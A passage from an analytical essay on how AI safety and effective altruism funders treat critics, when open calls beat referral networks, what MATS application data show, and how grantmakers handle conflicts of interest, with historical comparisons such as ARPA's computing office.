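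Cremer then wrote a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), about how people had reacted. She and Kemp had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, and had picked about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. Many responded with care and improved the paper. Others accused the pair of bad intentions or tried to stop them from publishing. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

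Cremer did not report losing a grant. Senior scholars had privately warned her and her co-author that criticizing central figures could make it impossible to get money from EA funders, and she said she didn't know whether this was true. Even if it wasn't, people who believed the warnings had a reason to oppose publication, and the two lost friends in the arguments that followed. A funder that never retaliates can therefore still be part of the reason why criticism harms the critic.

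Several funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism whose work the paper criticised, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for in-depth critical work. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any of his decisions. Someone from Open Philanthropy said whoever had warned the pair had not spoken for the organisation, and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in funding critiques of popular ideas.

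These replies are good evidence that the people who wrote them didn't want to suppress the paper. They are weaker evidence of how a grantmaker will judge a critic's next proposal, since a person can sincerely value criticism and still find the critic's judgement less convincing afterwards.

Some readers attributed the hostility to the paper itself. One commenter found it too broad, with many assertions and few worked-out arguments, and asked whether the threat to the authors' funding was real or imagined. The commenter thought that penalising critics for disagreeing would be terrible, but that funders should eventually stop paying people who argue badly. The commenter acknowledged that this is difficult because someone who holds the dominant view has to decide which criticisms are bad.

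Cremer thought reviewers had demanded much more evidence from her paper than from papers closer to orthodox views. She said the best predictor of a negative reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. This is her impression of a small group, and the reviewers who identified strongly with EA may also have known more of the counterarguments. A fairer test would give reviewers two papers of similar quality, one defending the dominant approach and one attacking it, and compare the scores.

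### Critics who hide their names

In January 2023, ten people calling themselves ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a very long criticism of the EA movement. They said they were anonymous for a reason. They thought EA was too homogenous, hierarchical and insular, with strong barriers to what they called "deep" critiques, meaning those that question its central beliefs or its distribution of power.

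ConcernedEAs explained elsewhere that they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep public criticism was safe. They accepted that funders who promised to welcome criticism meant it, but they saw few, if any, deep critics getting money, so they found the promise hard to rely on.

A costly signal is an action that a funder who punished critics would be unlikely to take. Suppose a researcher believes there is an 80 percent chance that a funder tolerates criticism. Tolerant and intolerant funders would both say they welcome it, so she should still believe 80 percent after reading such a statement. But suppose a tolerant funder would renew a fierce critic's grant half the time, and an intolerant one only 5 percent of the time. After seeing a renewal, she should raise her estimate to

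(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 98 percent

By the same reasoning, a lack of funded critics should worry her a little, though less if few critics applied or their proposals were poor.

One commenter on *Doing EA Better* thought it circular to publish anonymously and then cite anonymous publication as evidence of fear. He asked which major critics had suffered serious consequences, apart from the Cremer and Kemp case. He mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had criticised EA views on economic growth when very young and had done well afterwards. ConcernedEAs replied that few examples should be expected because fear stops people from publishing. They also thought the commenter was a poor judge because his views were close to orthodoxy.

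Both sides have a point, but the reply would make the claim of widespread fear impossible to disprove if any number of examples counted in its favour. Aschenbrenner's success is also limited evidence, because a disagreement about economic growth doesn't threaten anyone's reputation or power.

Other people hide their names for less troubling reasons. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023), a discussion of anonymous accounts on the EA Forum, one contributor pointed out that pseudonyms are normal on most forums and was pleasantly surprised by how many people in EA share controversial opinions under their real names. So the number of anonymous accounts is a poor measure of fear. ConcernedEAs stated their reasons, so we know more about why they hid their names, but not how many others feel the same.

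Anonymity also makes claims harder to check. Someone on the forum accused Open Philanthropy of undermining a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but withheld the project's name to avoid hurting its chances of future funding. The writer later added that they had partly misunderstood what happened. Readers can't correct such a mistake themselves if they don't know which project is involved.

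Members may fear one another as well as funders. *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*, written a few months after Cremer's piece, describes this fear within the movement and says that people treated even modest suggestions about an organisation as attempts at sabotage. If this is common, a funder's promise would remove only part of the risk of speaking.

### Complaints from 2025 and 2026

Later complaints are more about what funders are willing to be associated with. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), Habryka claimed that Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be obviously low-risk, because staff didn't talk to the donor enough to argue for exceptions. If he is right, grantees would have reason to avoid controversy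 even if nobody at the funder disliked them or their criticism. The hosts warned listeners that the conversation was one-sided.

Habryka's public criticism of Moskovitz, a major donor, did not make cooperation impossible, since Moskovitz is now helping to fund Habryka's Lightcone Commons. But Habryka is one of the best-known people in the field and has other supporters, so a researcher on her first grant can't assume that she would get the same treatment.

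The former head of the Center for AI Policy attacked the main funders only after his group had closed, when he had less to lose. Critics often speak after their relationship with a funder has ended, which makes their complaints easy to dismiss as resentment. But we would also expect this timing if current grantees were withholding criticism.

By 2026, people on the EA Forum had also begun to worry that Anthropic's co-founders, who have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, could end up funding organisations that evaluate the company. One writer suggested checking, over five years, whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth wouldn't prove that donors were punishing these groups, since their work might be less good or less suited to large budgets, but normal growth would be evidence against it.

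### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled grants on AI governance and policy, tried to correct such claims in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that the organisation declined most of the funding opportunities it saw, for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular rejections were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also wanted grantees to criticise leading AI companies more often.

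High rejection rates make a rejected critic's suspicion of retaliation unreliable. If a funder rejects 90 percent of all proposals, 18 out of 20 critics will typically be rejected even if nobody minds what they wrote. If their criticism halved their chances, 19 would be. A critic couldn't tell from her own rejection whether her criticism had hurt her chances, and the rest of the field would need far more cases to tell. But when a funder rarely explains its rejections, applicants have to guess the reason, and some will guess retaliation.

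The rumour among critics that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre turned out to be partly true. Muehlhauser said it was far from accurate, but confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said his team recommended such work to other donors, and that good projects were scarcer than money.

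When readers doubted how often grantees criticised AI companies, he posted examples that a colleague had collected. He later withdrew two examples involving journalists because Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication where they worked. The rest showed that some people it funded or employed had publicly criticised AI companies.

None of this directly concerns criticism of the funder itself. A grantmaker may be happy to support someone who thinks AI is harmless, or who attacks a company, but feel differently about someone who publicly calls the grantmaker's decisions incompetent. A commenter in the same thread agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with its critics, but his best guess was that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through. He gave no example of this happening.

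Transformer's article on insularity is some evidence against the strongest version of the fear, that grantees cannot criticise grantmakers, because it included criticism of grantmakers' influence even though Coefficient Giving is the outlet's main funder. But an individual researcher has less protection than a news outlet, which is expected to criticise and whose funder would look bad if it objected.

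### Can prizes for criticism help?

Funders have also paid for criticism through contests. A 2022 contest invited critiques of effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest invited essays that might change the funder's views about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Prizes give people a reason to spend weeks on an argument that would otherwise earn them nothing, and holding a contest publicly commits the funder to reading the entries.

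Contests also change which criticism is safe. Someone who enters one is doing what the funder asked, on a subject the funder chose, before judges the funder accepts. The person who most fears retaliation may instead want to say that a particular grantmaker has a conflict of interest, or that a friend's celebrated project has failed. She has to raise this uninvited, and the person she criticizes may have no warning.

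*How democratic is effective altruism really* argues that effective altruism encourages criticism as long as it doesn't threaten the movement's financial or ideological foundations. A defender of the movement answered a similar complaint by asking which movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt. That is a fair question about prizes and grants for hostile work, but people who worry about retaliation are asking only to keep getting money for their ordinary research after they have criticised someone.

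Prizes also reward only the winners. Suppose a contestant has a 5 percent chance of winning $20,000 and a 2 percent chance of losing a $60,000 grant because of what she writes. On average, the prize is worth $1,000 to her and the risk costs her $1,200, so she might not enter even though someone with no grant to lose would.

A funder could find out whether its contests made criticism safer by tracking the grants that entrants later received. It would compare entrants who had criticised the funder's own decisions with entrants of similar ability who had criticised something more remote. The entrants who lost matter most, because a funder has an obvious interest in treating a critic it has just praised well. It would also help to know how many current grantees entered.

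### Why silence tells us little

No published survey appears to measure how often AI safety researchers withhold criticism, or whether they mainly fear for their friendships, grants or jobs. The testimony shows that some people are afraid, and that at least a few have suffered socially for voicing criticism. It can't show how common either is, because people with a bad experience have more reason to write about it, while those who are most afraid may write nothing.

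The number of public critics doesn't show how many people are keeping their objections quiet. Suppose ten of the 100 people in a field publicly criticise its main funder. There might be 30 others with serious objections who haven't spoken, or only two.

A survey could distinguish between these cases, but frightened people may not trust one run by a funder or by someone they know. One way round this is to ask each person to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have withheld a criticism in the past year for fear of losing money. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. But if 65 percent say "yes", the true share is about

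2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 30 percent

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points in either direction, so the method would suit a large survey better than a single fund's grantees. The method also measures fear, which may not match the real risk. A funder would have to compare critics' later grants with those of similar applicants to learn whether the fear was justified.

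### Is dissent cheaper under anonymous peer review?

Anonymous referees can reject a friend's paper without the friend knowing who did it. They also criticise because an editor asked them to, so the author has less reason to take the criticism personally. This makes one kind of dissent less risky than it would be in a trust network, where a grantmaker may ask for an opinion by phone and everyone knows who was consulted.

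Anonymity protects referees less in a small field. If only five people understand a method well enough to review it, its inventor has a one in five chance of guessing the referee, and a better chance if he recognises the arguments. The editor or grantmaker also knows who wrote the review, and may be the person whose good opinion the referee most needs. A referee can also use anonymity to damage a rival.

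Confidential refereeing gives even less protection to authors. A researcher normally has to sign a published criticism, and usually has to give her name when she applies to a funder with an unpopular idea. The biomedical fields in the study of scientists' deaths had long relied on confidential refereeing, but outsiders still stayed away until the star scientist died.

If the funder also hid applicants' names, as the US medical school did in its grant competition, a known critic could submit a proposal without her reputation affecting the first round of scores. The funder would have to learn who she was before paying her, but by then it would have a score from people who didn't know, and anyone who wanted to reject her would have to explain why they disagreed with that score.

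## At what size or maturity does the balance shift?

A funder that relies on referrals misses some good people, but an open call costs money even if it finds nobody. A call pays for itself when

*M* × *d* × *V* > *F* + *n* × *c*

*M* is the number of strong candidates who would apply but whom the trust network misses, and *d* is the share of them found through the call. *V* is the value of funding one of them, minus the grant. *F* is the fixed cost of running the call, *n* is the number of applicants, and *c* is the cost of vetting each one.

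### A small field and a large one

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a call finds half of the strong candidates the network misses, and that funding each one is worth $100,000. The call costs a fixed $100,000 plus $500 to vet each applicant.

| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates | 20 | 200 |
| Share the network knows | 90% | 50% |
| Strong candidates the network misses | 2 | 100 |
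| Applicants | 100 | 2,000 |
| Gain from the call | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of the call | $150,000 | $1.1 million |

The call loses $50,000 in the small field and nets $3.9 million in the large one. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. If the network in the large field still knew 90 percent of the strong candidates, it would miss only 20 of them. The call would then gain $1 million and cost $1.1 million, losing money even in a field ten times as large. In the small field, the call would break even if the network missed three candidates instead of two, since the gain and the cost would both be $150,000.

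Size does help by spreading the fixed cost. Dividing both sides of the rule by the number of applicants gives

*M*/*n* > (*c* + *F*/*n*) / (*d* × *V*)

With 100 applicants, the balance shifts only if more than 3 percent of them are strong people the network has missed. With 2,000 applicants, that threshold falls to 1.1 percent. It never falls below 1 percent, however many people apply, because vetting each applicant costs $500.

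Growth matters mostly because grantmakers' networks rarely grow as fast as the field. Suppose each of five grantmakers can judge 150 people, directly or through a trusted contact, and their circles overlap only by chance. In a field of 1,100 people, they can together judge about 52 percent. If the field triples and they make no new contacts, the share falls to 21 percent. If all five know the same 150 people, the figures are 14 and 5 percent, and hiring a sixth grantmaker from the same circle would not raise either one.

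*EA is too reliant on personal connections* predicted that growth would either make people who rely on connections less effective or split the community into groups small enough for personal connections to keep working. Its author thought both would be hard to notice from the inside. This seems right, since a grantmaker's contacts will keep recommending good people, and the grantmaker will never meet the ones those contacts miss. Chris, the commenter who worried about shared aims, agreed that connections would cover less of a larger community but saw no reason to accept the downsides of changing yet. The author replied that the downsides might be greater and more sudden for a community that hadn't prepared.

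In the example, holding a call too early wastes $50,000, while not holding one in the large field forgoes $3.9 million. If real costs are at all similar, a funder should try a call before it is sure it needs one. Even a call that loses money gives the funder some idea of how many strong candidates it doesn't know.

### Which assumptions move the threshold?

The large field has a comfortable margin, but several changes would remove it.

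| Change in the large field | Gain | Cost | Does the call pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $1.1 million | Yes |
| The network knows 90% of strong candidates | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | No |
| Funding a strong candidate is worth $20,000 | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | No |
| 5,000 more weak people apply | $5.0 million | $3.6 million | Yes |
| 5,000 more weak people apply, and detection falls to 30% | $3.0 million | $3.6 million | No |
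| 10% of the original weak applicants get $60,000 each | $5.0 million | $12.5 million | No |

Any call will fund some weak candidates, and the last row shows this cost, which the rule leaves out. If 190 of the 1,900 weak applicants got $60,000 each and achieved nothing, the funder would waste $11.4 million, more than twice what the call gains. To break even, it could fund no more than about 3.4 percent of weak applicants. A funder that accepts applications from strangers therefore needs strict vetting, even if that means rejecting some good people.

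This conclusion depends heavily on how much funding a strong researcher is worth to the funder. At $250,000, the call would break even despite the wasted grants. Someone who believes in hits-based giving might choose a much higher figure, and would then favour an open call in almost any field with a few undiscovered people. Two funders can therefore agree on how many candidates the network misses but disagree about whether to look for them.

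The large call could absorb the expense of up to 7,800 extra weak applications and still be worthwhile, provided the assessors could still recognise the strong candidates. Language models increase the number of applications and may also make strong candidates harder to recognise. When anyone can produce a fluent research plan in a few minutes, fluency is no longer evidence of ability, and assessors have to look for other evidence.

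MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) reports that a detection tool rated at least one answer as almost certainly AI-generated in 37 percent of 2,104 applications for the training programme's summer 2026 cohort. On the question with the widest coverage, mentors put 5.1 percent of applicants with such an answer on their ranked lists of people to accept, compared with 9.7 percent of applicants whose answer looked human.

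The detector makes mistakes, and it may flag people who used a language model only to correct the English in an answer they wrote themselves. Even if it were always right, automatically rejecting everyone it flags would be a poor policy. About 22 of the 430 people with a flagged answer to that question made it onto a mentor's list. Rejecting all 430 would save $215,000 at the example's vetting cost, less than three strong candidates are worth.

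A funder can also spend less on unpromising applications by vetting in stages. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short, scored the rest against set criteria, and let roughly the top 600 apply to particular mentors. In the large field, spending $50 on each of the 2,000 applicants and $500 on each of the best 600 would cost $400,000 instead of $1 million. The $600,000 saved equals the value of six strong candidates, so the quick screen is worth using only if it rejects fewer than six strong candidates whom full vetting would have found.

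The vetting cost may also be higher than it looks. If $500 pays for half a day of a grantmaker's time, 2,000 applications take 1,000 days, or about four and a half people working for a year. When grantmakers are scarce, their time is worth as much as the other grants they could have made with it. Coefficient Giving paused its AI governance call partly for this reason.

### Why maturity counts separately

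A larger field has more applicants and usually more strong people whom the network misses. Once a field is mature enough for people to judge work by shared standards, a call for applications identifies more of the strong people outside the network, and each applicant takes less time to assess.

A small field can therefore be ready for an open call if it is mature. Suppose the small field in the example were a branch of mathematics in which any competent assessor could check a proof. If assessors identified 90 percent of the strong candidates the network missed, the call would gain $180,000 and cost $150,000. In the large field, assessors might disagree so much about what counts as good work that they identified only 10 percent. The call would then gain $1 million and cost $1.1 million, even though the network missed 100 strong candidates.

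Shared standards also make it less useful to know a researcher personally. In a field where researchers routinely repeat each other's experiments and publish what they find, a stranger could check Ana's results without asking her former colleague. Acquaintance would still have some value, because the colleague knows whether she finishes what she starts. A mature field can also have less need for open calls for proposals, because a grantmaker can discover unknown researchers by reading its journals.

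MATS has some data on how mature AI safety is. Each mentor's team used to review its own applicants. The programme moved part of this review to central reviewers for one cohort, then centralised the process for summer 2026. According to MATS (2026), mentors rated the fellows about as highly after the partial change as before it, with averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts. Central review therefore seems to have caused no visible harm or improvement. Ratings for the summer 2026 fellows did not exist yet.

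The same analysis suggests that applications are a weak guide to later performance. In three cohorts, information from the application explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings. These figures probably understate how well applications predict performance, because mentors don't rate the weakest applicants, who were never admitted. The analysis has no named author and isn't entirely consistent. For example, its summary gives about 25 percent as the most that applications can explain, but the figure for one cohort is 34 percent.

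A standard coding test predicted who would get into MATS but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. A field can thus adopt a shared standard that measures the wrong thing and look more mature without being any better at judging strangers. The mentors' ratings are also imperfect, because their scores for fellows on several qualities mostly reflected a single overall impression.

### What referees add at MATS

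References are a more direct, though still rough, test of what acquaintance adds. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026), mentors ranked 19.6 percent of summer 2026 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of the others. The referee may not have caused the difference, since applicants with such a referee have often already worked in the field.

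MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that fellows in the previous cohort with a referee from an AI safety organisation received slightly higher ratings than other fellows (7.65 compared with 7.31). But among the 59 fellows with enough data, adding referee type to the central reviewers' scores did not improve predictions. We would expect this if shared criteria already captured most of the information in an insider's recommendation.

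This evidence is weak, however. It comes from one small group of people who had all been admitted, and a referee's employer is only a rough sign of whether the mentor knew or trusted the referee. MATS selects people for a few months of supervised research, whereas a grantmaker deciding whether to give someone $2 million to start an organisation needs to know much more about their character, which central reviewers may find harder to score.

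The figures on references can also be used to estimate how many good people an open application finds outside the network. Mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants. Of these, 49 had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 140 did not. Those 140 were 6.4 percent of all applicants, well above the 1.1 percent needed in the example's large field. Some of them surely knew people in AI safety without naming them as referees, and being on a mentor's list doesn't make someone a strong researcher. But even if only one in five was both strong and unknown to the network, that would be about 1.3 percent of applicants, still above the 1.1 percent needed.

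MATS doesn't rely only on strangers' judgement, either. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* describes a chain of trust in which advisers choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows, so staff don't have to be experts in every subject. The programme is open to applicants, but people at the top of the chain still influence what applicants can research there. A funder that copied this arrangement could find new people without necessarily widening the range of ideas.

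### Evidence that networks have an optimum

Some research on business and the arts has found that close ties help up to a point and then become harmful. In *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (1997), the sociologist Brian Uzzi reported on fieldwork at 23 New York dress firms, some of which dealt with each other mainly on price while others relied on long relationships. He concluded that close relationships save time and help firms adapt and reach agreements that benefit both sides. Past a threshold, though, they leave firms vulnerable to outside shocks and cut them off from information beyond their network.

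In a companion study, Uzzi (1996) used data on the ties of all New York's "better dress" firms. Firms organised in networks were more likely to survive than those that kept their partners at arm's length, but the advantage reversed past a threshold.

Both dangers have parallels in research funding. A grantmaker whose contacts all know the same candidates is cut off from information. A shock came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its owners' foundation, and many people in effective altruism lost their expected funding at once.

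But Uzzi's threshold concerns how much a firm relies on close partners, not how many firms are in the industry, so a funder can't use it to decide that a field of 500 people is small enough for referrals and one of 1,000 is too large. Heavy reliance on close partners may also be a result of failure rather than a cause, since other firms may refuse to do business with a failing one. And survival is a weaker measure of success for research groups than for firms, because a group can survive for years on a funder's goodwill without producing anything useful.

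Uzzi and Jarrett Spiro found a similar pattern in *Collaboration and Creativity* (2005), a study of people who made Broadway musicals between 1945 and 1989. They calculated how far the network was a "small world", in which people form tight groups but short chains of acquaintances still connect them. In outline, the measure is

*Q* = (*C* / *C*ᵣ) / (*L* / *L*ᵣ)

*C* is how often two people who have both worked with a third have also worked with each other, and *L* is the average number of steps between two people. *C*ᵣ and *L*ᵣ are the values for a random network of the same size. Musicals did best, financially and with critics, when *Q* was between low and very high. When *Q* was low, teams had few links through which to share ideas and judge each other's reputations, and when it was very high, the same people and conventions kept circulating.

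Broadway is closer to research than dressmaking is, because a musical needs new ideas and a team that can work together. But the study covers only 45 years, and its hundreds of musicals share one value of *Q* per year because *Q* describes the whole network. Costs and audience tastes also changed over those decades, which makes it hard to isolate the network's effect. Broadway producers learn within weeks whether the public likes a show, so they can correct a bad choice of team much sooner than a research funder can.

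Someone could calculate *Q* for AI safety from lists of co-authors, but there is no reason to expect the value that worked best on Broadway to apply. Both studies make it plausible that a network can become too close-knit, but neither shows when a research funder should start looking outside it.

### From a circle of colleagues to a specialty

*The Development of a Scientific Specialty* (1972), by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins, describes how a research specialty grows. His example was the phage group, biologists who helped found molecular biology by studying viruses that infect bacteria. The group began as a few people who were interested in the same problem but had little organised contact. They became a communication network, then a cluster of close colleagues and students around a few leaders. Finally, their work became an established specialty, with members at many institutions and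 recruits who had never met the founders.

The phage group also shows how people can create shared standards deliberately. In 1944 its leader, Max Delbrück, persuaded colleagues to concentrate on the same seven viruses so that they could compare results. From 1945 a summer course taught the methods to newcomers. If a biologist had taken the course and used the standard viruses, a stranger knew how to judge the results. The group therefore gained some maturity well before it grew large.

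Mullins's stages suggest that referrals should work best in the network and cluster stages, when a few leaders can reach most competent people. But a field's features don't all move through the stages at the same pace. AI safety has large training programmes and a growing presence in universities, as a specialty would, yet many of its researchers still live and work close to each other in a few cities.

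### ARPA's computing office

In October 1962 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked at MIT and at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), to run a new computing research programme. At the time, most computer users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results. Licklider wanted people to use computers interactively. Few researchers shared this aim, and he knew many of those who did.

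Licklider talked to people he thought were good, encouraged them to propose ambitious projects, and gave their institutions large sums over several years, rather than asking strangers to compete for the money before a panel. The biggest early project was MIT's Project MAC, led by Robert Fano, who traced it to a conversation with Licklider on a train after a conference in November 1962. Licklider also funded groups at Stanford, Carnegie Tech and Berkeley, and Douglas Engelbart at the Stanford Research Institute. In a 1963 memo, he jokingly addressed his grantees as members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network".

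Researchers with ARPA money developed computers that many people could use at once and made early advances in interactive graphics. Engelbart demonstrated the mouse and linked documents in 1968, and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, connected its first computers in 1969. The grants also helped build some of the leading university computer science departments.

ARPA began using open competition for parts of this work while the old network still ran the office. In 1968 Lawrence Roberts, who managed the ARPANET project, sent about 140 companies a detailed specification for the machines that would pass messages between computers. He received roughly a dozen bids, and BBN, Licklider's old employer, won. Roberts could invite strangers to compete because he was able to describe what he wanted and check whether a bidder could deliver it. Licklider could not have written such a specification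 for interactive computing in 1962.

Pressure for more formal procedures in the rest of the programme came largely from outside the field. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded by the Defense Department to relate directly to a military function. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, demanded that researchers explain what they were trying to do, how it differed from existing work, what it would cost and how to tell whether it had succeeded. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 then made open solicitation the normal route for federal contracts, including those for research.

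These changes came about because politicians and managers wanted a justification for public spending that people outside the network could check, not because anyone had calculated that the field had become too large for personal trust. Private donors face less of this pressure, so they may keep relying on referrals long after a public agency would have had to stop.

ARPA is a favourable example for defenders of trust networks, but people remember it because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often a well-connected official with a large budget produces nothing of value. We also can't know what researchers at less favoured universities would have done with the money. Conflicts of interest were possible too, since Licklider returned to MIT after leaving the agency and became director of Project MAC, which he had funded.

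The office also had two safeguards that make a trust network less dangerous and that a private funder may lack. First, its grantmakers left quickly. Licklider left in 1964, after less than two years, and his successors also served short terms, so no one person could choose the field's researchers for decades, although the successors came from the same circle. Second, computing researchers, including those the office rejected, could seek money from other federal agencies and from companies.

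### Where does AI safety stand?

An estimate from September 2025 put the number of full-time workers in AI safety at about 1,100, compared with about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical work, and around 500 did policy, governance, advocacy and related work. The number of technical workers had been growing by about 21 percent a year, and extrapolating from that rate gives roughly 750 by autumn 2026.

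The estimate covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many university researchers. One academic pointed out that his centre had about 18 technical staff, while the estimate gave it 10. The estimate also overcounts in places. A researcher at another centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on the kind of AI governance the estimate was meant to cover. The true total could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

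In March 2026, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker spent 20 minutes estimating that there were 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers. The estimate rises to between 70 and 90 if it includes programme leaders, advisers and people in similar positions. With 30 to 60, there is one grantmaker for every 18 to 37 people in the field. The same person expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

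A grantmaker can get to know 37 people well. If the grantmakers divided the field among themselves and shared what they knew, together they could know nearly all its established researchers. In practice, they probably know many of the same prominent people and few of the obscure ones, but the established field isn't obviously too large for referrals.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications in five successive cohorts as 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. The summer 2026 cohort, the last of the five, drew about twice as many applications as the estimated number of people in the whole field the year before. It was the largest cohort MATS had planned, but it had only 120 places (MATS, *Summer 2026*). MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, so the number of people it assesses could rise further (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*,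 2026).

Applications to be a MATS fellow were also growing faster than the number of working researchers, at 1.8-fold a year compared with 1.25-fold, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*. If both rates continued for three years, there would be about three times as many applications per working researcher. The twentyfold rise over three years that Transformer reported works out to about 2.7-fold a year, so the two sources probably cover different periods or count applications differently.

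More applications don't necessarily mean more strong candidates. MATS has become better known and easier to apply to, so many of the additional applicants may be weak. The share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 percent over the first four cohorts, then fell to 8 percent in summer 2026. But the education figures for the summer 2026 cohort add up to only 75 percent, so the fall may come from a change in how MATS recorded degrees.

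These figures suggest that the balance has shifted for some kinds of AI safety grant but not for others. A funder choosing someone to lead a large new organisation may be able to ask about most of the plausible candidates. A funder offering small grants to newcomers can't, because thousands of people now try to enter the field and it has only dozens of grantmakers. Ana is one of these newcomers, and grantmakers may never hear of her through a network that serves established researchers well.

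### Does any source support a numerical threshold?

None of the evidence supports a rule such as "use open calls once a field has 500 people". *EA is too reliant on personal connections* does not propose a number. Uzzi's thresholds describe the mix of ties between firms, the Broadway optimum describes the structure of a network, and ARPA became more formal largely for political reasons. The decision rule gives a threshold only after a funder supplies the inputs. For AI safety, nobody seems to have measured the most important input, the number of strong candidates the network misses.

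A funder could estimate it by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later see how many of a second catch have marks. The funder would first ask its contacts to list every strong candidate they know, then hold an open call and have assessors who haven't seen the list pick out the strong applicants. Suppose the contacts name 60 strong people, the call finds 40, and 24 are in both groups. The estimated total is

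60 × 40 / 24 = 100

and the network misses about 40 of them.

The method assumes that people on the contacts' list are no more likely than others to appear among the strong applicants. In a close-knit field, though, they probably hear about the call sooner and know better how to write an application for it. The overlap between the list and the strong applicants would then be too large, and the estimate of missed candidates too low. If even that low estimate justified an open call under the rule, the funder could be fairly confident that it should hold one.

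## How do AI safety funders handle applicants they know?

In a field of about 1,100 people, grantmakers will often know an applicant, whether the application came through a referral or an open call. A funder can let the grantmaker decide anyway, disclose the tie, or give the decision to someone else. AI safety funders have tried all three and argued publicly about which does the least harm.

### The case for funding friends

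Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, gave the most direct defence of funding friends in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). He judges grants by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. By this measure, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky is therefore willing to fund projects that are more than 90 percent likely to fail, if a success would be large enough. One of his examples is Katharine McCormick, who took advice from the campaigner Margaret Sanger and paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when other funders avoided it.

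Karnofsky argues that if an idea had strong evidence and expert opinion behind it, someone else would probably have funded it already. The best remaining ideas will therefore look unpromising to most people. Those who see their promise will tend to share the funder's outlook, and some will be the funder's friends. He concludes that a funder looking for hits shouldn't put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. Another post from Open Philanthropy describes choosing grants mainly by the people involved, and deferring to them on the details, as ideal for this kind of giving. Knowing the applicant is even more useful under that approach.

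Karnofsky was frank about the costs. Open Philanthropy looked for specialists with strong connections in their fields, so some of its staff were friends with many of the people best suited to be grantees. He himself lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism. He wrote that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it, which brought a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". To reduce the risk, staff were to:

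- disclose relevant ties to the people making the decision;
- look for other viewpoints and the best counter-arguments;
- understand the most important issues themselves where practical;
- ask how their relationships might be distorting their view;
- get input from colleagues without such ties.

After all that, he still expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends strongly supported and few other people cared about.

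The argument has two weak points. First, even if the best ideas start with few supporters, most ideas with few supporters may be bad. Suppose a funder's friends champion 100 projects that nobody else likes. Funding all 100 could be an excellent decision if five become hits, but if none do, the funder has wasted all the money. For years the funder would be unable to tell these cases apart, because both would involve enthusiastic friends and sceptical outsiders.

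Second, Karnofsky argues against an unusually strict rule, under which he would ask his friends to stop advising him and stop seeking money from Open Philanthropy. An ordinary recusal rule would let them continue doing both and only require him to let a colleague decide on their grants. His argument is a good reason to listen to friends but a much weaker reason to let a grantmaker approve a friend's grant.

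### Does Coefficient Giving still hold this view?

Coefficient Giving's newer explainer, *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps most of the 2016 article's reasoning. Staff still build "high-trust relationships" with the best-informed people in a field and still don't need consensus before making a grant. But the explainer omits the passage about conflicts and bubbles, as well as Karnofsky's account of his own friendships.

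The explainer also lists some new requirements that a stranger can check more easily. Coefficient Giving tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and it looks for strong track records. Grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track how accurate their forecasts were. The organisation suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant.

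Leaving out the passage doesn't change the policy. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* briefly argues, as the passage did, that ruling out grants to people its staff know would mean passing over some of its best chances to do good. Coefficient Giving's current rules also let staff investigate grants to people they know, subject to review.

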